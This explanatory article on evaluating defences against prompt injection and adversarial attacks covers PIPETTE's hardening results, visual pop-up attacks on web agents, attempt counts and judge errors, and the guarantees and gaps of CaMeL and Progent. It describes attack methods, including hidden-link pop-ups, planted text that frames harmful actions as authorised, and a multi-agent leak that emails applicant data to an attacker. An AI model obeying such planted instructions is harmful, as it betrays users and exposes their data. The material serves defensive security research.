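| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
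|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith supplied the larger collection in all four comparisons, and its attacks produced the weaker defence in three. Only the first gap, 19 against 11, is large; the others amount to one or two cases. Even the first is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent and the copies equally robust.

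The 40 cases are also unusual because He and colleagues chose ones in which static attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B. They tested only 40 because running both searches on all 420 available cases could have taken 209,160 agent runs per defence.

The results show that the size of a collection of attacks is a poor guide to its value. They don't establish that a larger collection makes a worse defence, because PIPETTE's own collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it produced the strongest defence in every row.

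### Counting attacks and covering kinds

He and colleagues suspect that the older tools keep producing the same attacks. Once a tool finds a working trick, such as persuading the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for using that trick again. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that the tool satisfied its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

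Rewording an attack increases the number of attacks in an evaluation but not its coverage, which grows only when testers find a new way to redirect the agent. If there are ten kinds of attack, 400 attacks spread over all ten cover more than 7,000 rewordings of two kinds, which leave the other eight untested.

To measure coverage, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack works, leaving out the details of the task. They reduced these descriptions to 32 basic strategies. Another model then graded how fully the strategies explained a separate set of attacks held out from the tools, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rounds. PIPETTE, which gets an extra reward for successful attacks that its known strategies can't explain, reached about 0.6.

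These scores fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. He and colleagues also say they have not shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

Measuring coverage requires a list of the kinds of attack, and researchers have not agreed on one. *AutoPI* (2026) presents another attack tool and reports the variety of its techniques as a separate result, whereas most earlier tools aimed to succeed with few queries. According to the paper, existing lists sort prompt injections by criteria such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route, and none sorts them by technique in a way suited to measuring coverage. Even a tester who covers every kind on a list can miss a kind that nobody has listed.

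Training a detector on the exact wording of an attack may help it less than one would expect. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined the training data of PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked. The data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in one half of a public benchmark and none from the other half. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the texts that carried an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that carried an unfamiliar one. Training on the exact attack gave it no visible advantage, although the comparison includes only nine unfamiliar attacks.

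### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

Changing the kind of attack can matter more than adaptation. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tests agents that browse websites for a user. In older tests, pop-ups contained explicit instructions to do something harmful. The new benchmark uses ordinary-looking notices, such as a request to sign in again, whose button leads to a download or to a page that the attacker controls. The address is in the page's code but not visible on the screen.

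The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a false sign-in form, and granting a permission. This gives 180 pages for each of two agents running on the same model. The screenshot agent sees only an image of the page, while the browser agent also gets a list of its buttons and other elements. Each agent runs three times on each page.

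The fixed attack uses the same pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model is told how the defence works and may revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance for up to ten rounds, based on the defence's responses. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack achieved its harmful outcome against four of the defences.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
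|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | not reported | 92% | not reported |
| WARD-2B, a detector trained on web attacks | 87% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| SnapGuard, a check of the screenshot's image and text | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction, a check of each action against the user's task | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| ICD, worked examples of caution in the prompt | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |

Across all the defences tested, the adaptive attack succeeded in about 92% of runs on each agent. The fixed attack averaged 81% on the browser agent and 78% on the screenshot agent, so most of the defences were already failing against an attack that had not been adapted to them.

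WARD-2B is the clearest case. It stopped every attack on both agents when the attacks were pop-ups from an older benchmark, which state their harmful request openly, but it stopped almost none on the new fixed pages. Its perfect score was accurate for the older kind of attack but did not predict its performance against the new kind.

SnapGuard did well against the fixed pages partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, and plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots set that check off. Once the attacker could change the page's appearance, most of the protection disappeared.

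To test whether the attacks transferred, the researchers took pages that had worked against the original model in at least two of three runs and tried them unchanged on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average success ranged from 84% to 95%, depending on the model and the type of agent. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only pages that had already worked. But they show that an attacker can develop pages on one model and use them against another, so limiting queries to the deployed agent may not protect it.

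The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The fixed attack's success rate then fell to 0% on both agents, but the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% on the screenshot agent and to 77% on the browser agent. The detector had apparently learned to distrust pop-ups in general, which a test containing only attacks would not have shown.

### Attempts, searches and scoring errors

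According to the web benchmark's paper, ten rounds of revision do not give an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. Success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed, and many published comparisons ignore differences in that number. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines a comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful. The second had to succeed with a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

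They then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They took 160 requests from another study and gave each one, unaltered, to the model Llama 2 7B 50 times with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88% on the same model, under a different scoring system. Much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power may therefore come from the number of attempts it makes.

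Two attacks can be compared fairly only if both get the same number of attempts. An evaluation used to make a security decision should allow as many attempts as a real attacker could make, which is rarely just one.

Reporting only the number of attempts isn't enough to show how strong a search was, because searches with nearly equal budgets can have very different success rates. In the PIPETTE study, one adaptive search had 250 attempts per case and the other 248. Against the model GPT-OSS-20B before PIPETTE's hardening, the first succeeded in 20 of 40 cases and the second in 37.

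Somebody also has to decide which attempts succeeded, and testers often leave this to another language model. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that this judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that attackers break exactly half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured attack success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if, for example, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The comparison is unfair even though the judge is equally accurate on both systems, because its errors lower the measured rate for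 the first and raise it for the second.

False positives matter more as the number of tries grows. With 392 tries per case, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100 would record at least one success in 98% of cases, even if no attack worked. Missed successes make a result of zero successes weaker evidence of security. If the judge detects only 80% of real successes, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 629 tries with no recorded success rises from 0.48% to 0.59%.

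Rando and colleagues also point out that if a defence filters the model's answers with something similar to the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have counted and let through those the judge misses. The defence can then score almost perfectly without being effective. AgentDojo and the web benchmark avoid most of these errors by using ordinary programs to check what the agent did. The web benchmark's check is still approximate, because it counts any text typed into the false sign-in form, whether or not the agent gave away a password.

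### Human testers and models that change

People find attacks that automated searches miss, so one way to improve an evaluation is to recruit many people to attack the system. *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. The success rate, measured as a share of all attempts, was as low as 0.5% for one model.

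That 0.5% is not the *p* in the earlier formula. The participants averaged nearly 600 attempts each and could learn as they went, so the rate combines attempts by beginners and experts, and includes both first guesses and refined attacks. A different group might have had a different success rate against the same model. The competition is much better evidence that people could break every model than of how hard the models were to break.

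The tested system may also change. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update many important models without announcing it, so outsiders can't be sure which version they are testing or whether an old result still holds. Testers can save successful attacks and rerun them after an update. The weakness remains if the attacks still work, but if they fail, the developer may have repaired it or only blocked those particular texts.

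A result can go out of date even if the defended system stays the same, because attackers get better tools. He and colleagues used a model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, to write the attacks in their adaptive searches. They accept that attacks might succeed more often with a larger budget.

### What a documented search is still worth

Advocates of systematic evaluation can accept nearly all of this but reply that a documented search with a stated budget is much easier for other people to compare, repeat and refute than a prose argument.

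The PIPETTE paper illustrates the point, because its account of the method lets readers find the study's weaknesses and challenge its main result. They can see that this result rests on 19 cases against 11, and how He and colleagues chose the cases. They can also see that neither adaptive search received instructions specific to PIPETTE, although the paper's threat model allows the attacker to know how the defence works. The searches learned from the agent's behaviour but did not exploit the defence's design.

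Comparing defences can be informative even when an evaluation underestimates every attack success rate. The same search succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B in 12 of 40 cases with an earlier defence, SecOPD, and in 2 of the same 40 with PIPETTE. A better search would probably raise both numbers, but the ranking is still useful evidence unless this search happens to be better suited to attacking one defence than the other.

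A documented search can also be run on the undefended model to check how strong the search is. The more successful of the two searches broke GPT-OSS-20B in 37 of 40 cases before hardening and 4 afterwards. It broke Llama-8B in 7 cases before hardening and 1 afterwards. The GPT-OSS-20B result is stronger evidence for the defence, because the search found many attacks on that model before hardening. It found few on Llama-8B even without the defence, so its later failures there are weaker evidence. This check is imperfect, since the weaknesses that remain after hardening may be harder to find than the original ones.

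Repeating a test requires access to the same system, which outsiders often lack when a company keeps its model private and updates it without announcing it. Documentation then helps readers judge the method but does not let them confirm the result.

A failed search still does not prove that no attack exists. The results of He and colleagues support the claim that two published searches, each with about 250 attempts per case and a small model writing the attacks, hijacked the hardened GPT-OSS-20B in at most 4 of 40 selected cases. Anyone with the model and a better search could test whether that number stays so low. The broader claim that the agent resists prompt injection would also cover attackers who know the defence's design, and neither search simulated them.

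## Whether formal models describe real attackers and systems

A proof covers only the attackers its threat model allows. Real attackers may do something the model rules out or attack a part of the system it omits, so a system can be insecure even when the proof is correct.

### A one-pixel shift

Most certificates of robustness for image classifiers use the bounded-perturbation model. The attacker receives an image *x* and may replace it with any image *x′* in the set

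$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon\},$$

where the bars stand for a measure of distance and ε is the limit.

A picture of 100 by 100 pixels might have a black left half and a white right half, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.007, the squares of the 10,000 changes add up to 0.49, so the Euclidean distance is 0.70. A certificate with a radius of 0.70, as in the earlier example of randomised smoothing, just covers this change. If the attacker instead moves the picture one pixel to the right, only one column changes, but its 100 pixels go from white to black, so the distance is 10. The certificate does not cover this shift, although hardly anyone would notice it.

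Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite such a shift as evidence that these distances are a poor guide to what people notice. They also doubt that attackers need to go unnoticed. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers could only use changes that nobody can see, but found no compelling example, and the attackers they did find had other constraints.

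| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The content must survive | Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector, and the viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped |
| The input must not look suspicious | A banned visitor wears a disguise in front of a face recognition camera and human guards |
| The payload must work | A spammer or malware author writes something new from scratch |
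| Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Researchers often justified the bounded model with the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some signs over.

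Let *S*(*x*) be the set of all inputs that serve the attacker's purpose. The defender needs the classifier to be right about everything in *S*(*x*), but the certificate covers only *B*(*x*, ε), the inputs within distance ε of *x*. When small changes leave the attack working, *B* lies inside *S*, so an attack found within *B* refutes the wider security claim, though a proof about *B* does not establish it. The bounded model is therefore more useful for showing that a defence is weak than for showing that it is strong.

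The criticism does not apply to every formal limit. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam, which limited how many features of a message the attacker could change and gave a realistic reason for that limit. Kloft and Laskov's limit on the attacker's share of traffic is also easier to defend, since an operator may be able to enforce it.

### Inside a deployed product

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, tried to attack deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they agree that the kind of adversarial example most often studied is not a significant concern for such systems, because most relevant attackers can't make tiny changes to a model's input and have no reason to limit themselves to them.

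Many of the vulnerabilities they found came from how ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it received data they were never meant to handle, and an attacker could exploit this to compromise the whole system. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these errors, and a certificate for one model would not have fixed them either, because it would not cover the code that connected the models.

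They also found that repairs could take a long time. Some code relied on a model's outputs having a particular distribution, so engineers had to keep the old version running alongside the new one until the new one had processed enough data. Attackers could still exploit weaknesses in the old version during that time.

Some findings by Evtimov and colleagues favour the defender. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a system should stop responding after several wrong inputs. In video, a physical object made to fool a model often worked in some frames and failed in others, and they propose treating this inconsistency as a possible sign of attack.

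Evtimov and colleagues' account would be more useful if outsiders could check it, but they don't name the product, count the vulnerabilities or report success rates. Several of them also worked for the company whose systems they examined. The paper is good evidence that failures of this kind occur, but it isn't evidence of how common they are in other products.

### Certificates that attackers can use

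Later work on certified classifiers confirms that a valid certificate can accompany a wrong answer. In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein altered images in ways that people hardly notice, although the altered images were mathematically far from the originals. Their method pushed each image so far into the wrong class that the classifier mislabelled it and certified that label as robust. The certificate was valid because images close to the altered one would have received the same wrong label.

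An operator can't tell from such a certificate whether someone has already tampered with the image. In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argued that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, partly because users may expect more from a "guaranteed" result than the theorem covers. They want practitioners to have better ways to judge certification schemes, and do not suggest abandoning certification.

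### Proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers have argued over the same problem for longer. Many of their proofs are reductions, which show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, that experts have failed to solve efficiently. Suppose that a reduction turns an attack taking *T* steps into a factoring method taking *cT* steps, and that factoring needs at least *F* steps. Then

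$$T \ge \frac{F}{c}.$$

If *F* is 2¹¹² and *c* is 2⁴⁰, the proof rules out attacks that take fewer than 2⁷² steps, whatever method the attacker uses. To write such proofs, cryptographers also had to define secure encryption exactly, which helped them recognise schemes that did not meet that definition.

In a paper circulated in 2004 and published in 2007, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the term "provable security" overstates what the proofs guarantee. They wrote that models can leave out real attacks, that some reductions have such a large *c* that the guarantee means little in practice, and that published proofs contain errors. One of their examples was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption that its designers published with a proof in 1994. In 2001, after people had trusted the proof for seven years, Victor Shoup found that it did not establish the strong form of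 security they had attributed to it. Other cryptographers soon repaired the result for RSA, the encryption method that OAEP was mostly used with, so the scheme survived.

A formal model can omit a real attack, as happened with SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Proofs about versions of its encryption used a model in which each message arrives whole, but a real server decrypts a length field first and then waits for that many bytes. In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson exploited this by sending bytes gradually and watching when the server reported an error. Each attempt had about one chance in 260,000 of recovering 32 bits of an encrypted message.

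Oded Goldreich, a theorist, replied to Koblitz and Menezes in 2006 that their criticism rested on misconceptions about research in theoretical cryptography. Paterson and Watson gave a more practical answer in 2010, when they published a model in which messages arrive in pieces and proved that another form of SSH encryption was secure in it. The earlier model had been explicit enough for them to see which assumption was wrong. That is an advantage over an informal argument, although it did not prevent the wrong assumption from being made.

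Proofs about learning-based systems often rest on assumptions that are harder to justify than those used in cryptography. A cipher has an exact specification, and its security proof can rest on the difficulty of factoring, which mathematicians have studied for a very long time. Nobody has shown that evading a spam filter is as hard as factoring, so a proof about the filter has to assume limits on the attacker instead.

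### A theorem about numbers that computers don't use

Even when a formal model describes the attacker correctly, a program can fail to implement the mathematics correctly. Differential privacy often protects a published count by adding random noise, and the privacy theorem assumes that the noise can be any real number. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so some values never occur.

Suppose a program adds noise to a count before publishing it, and the noise can only be −0.9, −0.2, 0.3 or 1.4. If the program publishes 10.3, the true count could be 10, with noise of 0.3, but not 11, which would require noise of −0.7. An attacker who already knows that the count is 10 or 11, depending on whether one person's record is included, can then be certain that it is 10.

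In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that real programs had this flaw, although with far more possible values. All four publicly available general-purpose systems for differentially private computation were vulnerable. The theorem still held for ideal noise, and Mironov proposed a modified method whose proof accounts for the rounding.

### Formalising the software around the model

These problems have led some researchers to stop trying to prove anything about the learned model. They assume that an attacker can fool it and try to guarantee that the surrounding software will limit the damage.

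In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could not interpret the text as part of the command, rather than by getting better at recognising hostile text. Ordinary language has no such structure, and a language model may follow an instruction wherever it appears. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation of instructions from other text has to happen outside the model.

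CaMeL, which researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2025, does this with two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it using the example of a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

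1. A privileged model reads the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. The interpreter runs the program, fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, in this case an email address.
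4. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter tags it as untrusted too. These tags, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a rule written in code. If the recipient is not already trusted, it can refuse or ask the user.

Hostile text in the email never reaches the model that plans, and the model that reads it can't act. Willison proposed this division into two models in 2023. CaMeL's designers pointed out that it was not enough, because an attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to stop this.

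### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is that untrusted data cannot change the plan. Let *q* be the user's request together with other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools, and let *u* be everything the tools return from untrusted sources. Then

$$P=\text{plan}(q), \qquad \text{actions}=\text{run}(P,u).$$

The attacker can influence *u* but not the plan *P*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. An attacker can still choose among the branches the plan already contains. For example, if the plan is to delete a calendar entry when an email says the meeting is cancelled, anyone who can send a convincing false email can get the entry deleted.

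The second guarantee is that the interpreter checks every action against the policies, which helps only if someone has written suitable policies and the tags are correct. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL's designers named its lack of formality as a limitation. The original system therefore applied ideas from formal security without being fully formally verified. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has since modelled the design mathematically. Under its theory, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that passes a test for being trusted.

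CaMeL also checks policies one action at a time, so it can't naturally express a requirement about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or passed on before the agent finishes. Their extension checks each plan against such rules before the plan runs, and has the model repair any plan that fails.

### What CaMeL leaves out

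CaMeL does not try to prevent false text. If a planted document leads the quarantined model to write a misleading summary, the agent may deliver that summary without breaking any rule. Narisetty and colleagues point out that people increasingly act on what agents write, so this omission could become more important.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request. A user who pastes hostile text into the request gives it the same authority as their own words.

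Information can also leak indirectly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that fetches a web page as many times as the value of a secret number. The program never sends the number, but the page's owner can learn it by counting the visits. The paper deserves some caution because Tallam and Miller work for a security company and cite the wrong work as the source for CaMeL. But according to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

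People have to write the policies and approve the exceptions. Willison notes that users who constantly receive approval requests may start to approve everything. An attacker could then succeed with the user's permission, even though the software worked as its designers intended.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a less obvious gap in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no additional policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's plan then included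 an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Each agent had kept to a plan based on what it considered trusted, but the system as a whole had not. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem affects nearly any hierarchy of agents that includes a tool returning untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the repair. The gap therefore hardly mattered for the benchmark's attacks, although it would matter to someone who aimed at it deliberately. (One of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov, was on the team that found it.)

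### The cost in completed tasks

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers report that an agent under attack completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The agent also used almost three times as much text with CaMeL, counting the models' input and output. Tallam and Miller cite a lower completion rate of 67%.

A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for such a guarantee, but AgentDojo may understate the loss. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. An agent that writes its whole plan in advance has little trouble with the others. Real tasks often contain surprises, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The agent has to follow this instruction to finish the purchase, even though it comes from an outside source.

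Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all need replanning and include helpful instructions from outside. They report that CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan severely reduce the number of these tasks completed. They deliberately chose tasks that are hard for CaMeL, so their benchmark is no more representative of all agent work than AgentDojo is. The size of CaMeL's effect depends on how predictable the work is, and it might be very small for an agent that files expense claims.

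Related designs also trade generality for safety. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that describes patterns that deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers think a less general agent can be worth having if it is safer.

A defence's guarantee may not carry over to a simpler system built on the same general idea. *INFUSE* (2026) replaced CaMeL's interpreter with a gate that checked an agent's commands against a policy derived from the user's request. It tested this gate and a similar adaptation of another defence, Progent, on 200 combinations of attack and task for each of five models, and found no measurable improvement in security. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which is appropriate because it did not test the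 full systems.

### Attacks adapted to Progent

Designers of such defences have mostly tested them with fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June 2026, point out that the twelve defences broken by Nasr and colleagues had also looked strong in fixed tests. They propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and adapts to it, and report a first run of that protocol on Progent. (Their abstract says that all these defences have only faced fixed attacks, but the paper itself describes adaptive tests by Progent's designers.)

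Progent checks each action against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can relax them during a task. The researchers targeted this model with planted text that presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step. They hoped the model would then permit it.

The experiment tested a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications. It paired each task with all of the attacker's goals and ran each pairing three times. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

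| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The Workspace results cannot show whether Progent stops attacks, because the agent ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. Excluding these results raises the three means to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

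In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded twice as often as the standard one. The increase of 1.8 percentage points is larger than the standard deviation in either condition (0.7 and 1.3), although Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as within one standard deviation. But the adaptive attack succeeded only about 8 times in 216 attempts, compared with about 4 for the standard attack, which is too few to show that adapting the attack helped.

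The lower rate on Slack may also reflect a weak attack. The researchers suspect that the polite disguise made the agent less likely to follow the planted instruction. They tried one handwritten attack against one defence, using one weak model, and did not test an optimised attack or one that uses only actions the policy already permits. They state these limits and say that the result has not been peer reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they had a commercial interest in Progent doing well.

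In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a university team, provides some independent support. The team used a language model to revise planted text repeatedly, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. They tested five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The revised attacks succeeded more often than the fixed ones against four defences, rising from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, but not against Progent. This is better evidence than a single handwritten attack, but the attacker did not know which defence was in use, so someone who has studied Progent's rules might still do better.

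### A filter for known secrets

The simplest protective software is a filter on a model's answers. Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, and a University of Michigan researcher tested one in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). The model held three secrets and some general instructions. Of the nine configurations, only the filter alone and the filter combined with all the other defences leaked nothing.

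The study counts any leak as a failure, even a fragment of the instructions or the assistant's name. When the researchers removed the filter from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks succeeded by this standard. But the worst of these scored 0.10, and revealing a single secret would have scored at least 0.30. So even without the filter, the other defences kept the secrets safe, at least from leaks that the scoring could detect.

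That qualification also applies to the filter's perfect record. The filter blocks an answer that contains pieces of the hidden instructions, and the scoring program looks for the secrets in much the same way. If the model encoded a secret or described it in other words, the filter would let it through and the scoring program would count no leak. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Rando and colleagues had warned about the same problem, in which a defence and its judge share a blind spot. (The total number of attacks is also unclear, since the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks but gives the total as 15,000.)

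The filter guarantees that certain strings will not appear in an answer, but the owner of a password wants nobody to learn it. The researchers suggest a better way to achieve that, which is to keep secrets out of the model's instructions wherever possible and let separate software use them. An attacker then can't get the password from the model, because the model never received it.

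## What evidence to require before deployment

How much evidence to require depends on what the model can access and what happens when it fails, so test results that are more than enough for one use may be far too little for another. For example, if an assistant's owner keeps a password out of the model's instructions, nobody needs much evidence that the model can keep a secret.

### How much is enough

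Whoever approves a deployment should know how much harm one failure does, whether people will notice failures and can reverse them, what an attacker stands to gain, how many attempts the attacker gets, and what protects the system if the model fails. A rough calculation shows how these factors combine. Let *n* be the number of attempts that attackers make before the defenders notice and respond, *s* the share of attempts that get past the model, *c* the share of those that other controls stop, and *h* the harm from each of the rest. Then

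$$\text{expected loss} = n \cdot s \cdot (1-c) \cdot h.$$

Quick detection lowers *n*, and the ability to reverse a failure lowers *h*. The attacker's gain matters because it affects whether anyone bothers to attack. If an attempt costs the attacker *k* and a success brings in *G*, attacks pay for themselves only while

$$s(1-c)G > k.$$

If *m* independent attempts to attack the model in testing all fail, *s* is below about 3/*m* with 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for 629 failed attempts. A use that requires a very low *s* therefore needs a great many test attempts. That number is a minimum, because attackers do not choose their attempts at random.

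### Three invented cases

The following cases are illustrations, and all their figures are invented.

A company's spam filter moves everything it blocks into a folder that users can review. A million spams arrive each month, 2% get past the filter, and each of those wastes about a cent's worth of somebody's time, so the monthly loss is $200. If the true share is 6%, the loss is $600. Users see the spam that gets through, and they can rescue legitimate messages from the folder. A prose argument and a trial on the users' own mail are therefore enough evidence, as long as the developers say that they expect the attackers to be bulk advertisers. Somebody should also watch the folder, because a poisoning attack would cause a sudden rise in blocked legitimate mail. But this evidence is not enough if the accounts department relies on the filter to stop false invoices, because one false invoice for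 $20,000 does as much harm as two million spams that get past the filter.

The second company receives 10,000 malicious files a year. Its malware detector misses 5% of them, other controls stop 90% of the 500 missed files, and cleaning up after each of the remaining 50 costs $4,000, for a yearly loss of $200,000. If the detector misses 7% instead, the loss rises to $280,000. If it misses 5% but the other controls share its weaknesses and stop only half of the missed files, the loss rises to $1 million. The company would therefore learn more by testing its other controls on the missed files than by measuring the detector more precisely. It should ask for a systematic evaluation of the detector and the other controls together, at several levels of attacker knowledge, because a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months.

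In the third case, an agent reads incoming email and pays invoices of up to $50,000. Anyone can write to it, each attempt costs an attacker about 50 cents, and the bank can't recall a payment after a few hours. With no other controls, attacks are profitable unless *s* is below 0.50/50,000, or 0.001%. To establish that it is, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success. At five cents a run, this would cost $15,000, which the company could probably afford. But the company would learn nothing about tricks that none of the attempts used, and the testers would have to start again after every update to the model.

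The company can reduce the testing it needs by limiting what the agent may do. If ordinary code caps the agent's payments at $500 a day and refers anything larger to a person, an attacker can gain no more than that. The threshold for *s* rises to 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 attempts to establish. If the code also blocks payments to any account that a person has not approved, most outsiders gain nothing by hijacking the agent, although a dishonest supplier on the approved list still might. Without these limits, no realistic amount of testing would justify letting the agent send payments.

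### What NIST asks for

Official texts do not set thresholds like these. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. NIST also "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should decide whether to use a system when attacks are possible and the available defences are limited.

The paper provides a vocabulary for threat models, covering the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also recommends that researchers who propose a defence try to break it themselves, and calls the design of defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible".

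NIST doesn't expect testing to rule out all unwanted behaviour. It cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. NIST still considers testing before deployment useful because it can block many kinds of attack and make attacks take more effort than attackers are willing to put in. This is the same reasoning as in the inequality above. But where a model could do serious harm, or people trust it with high-stakes decisions, NIST says that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing.

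### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, and two of its articles matter most here. The first, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and calls for measures against them "where appropriate". It does not say how to test those measures or how strong an attacker they must withstand. The Commission's task under this article is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. (Article 9 separately requires providers to manage risks and to test high-risk systems against metrics they have chosen in advance.)

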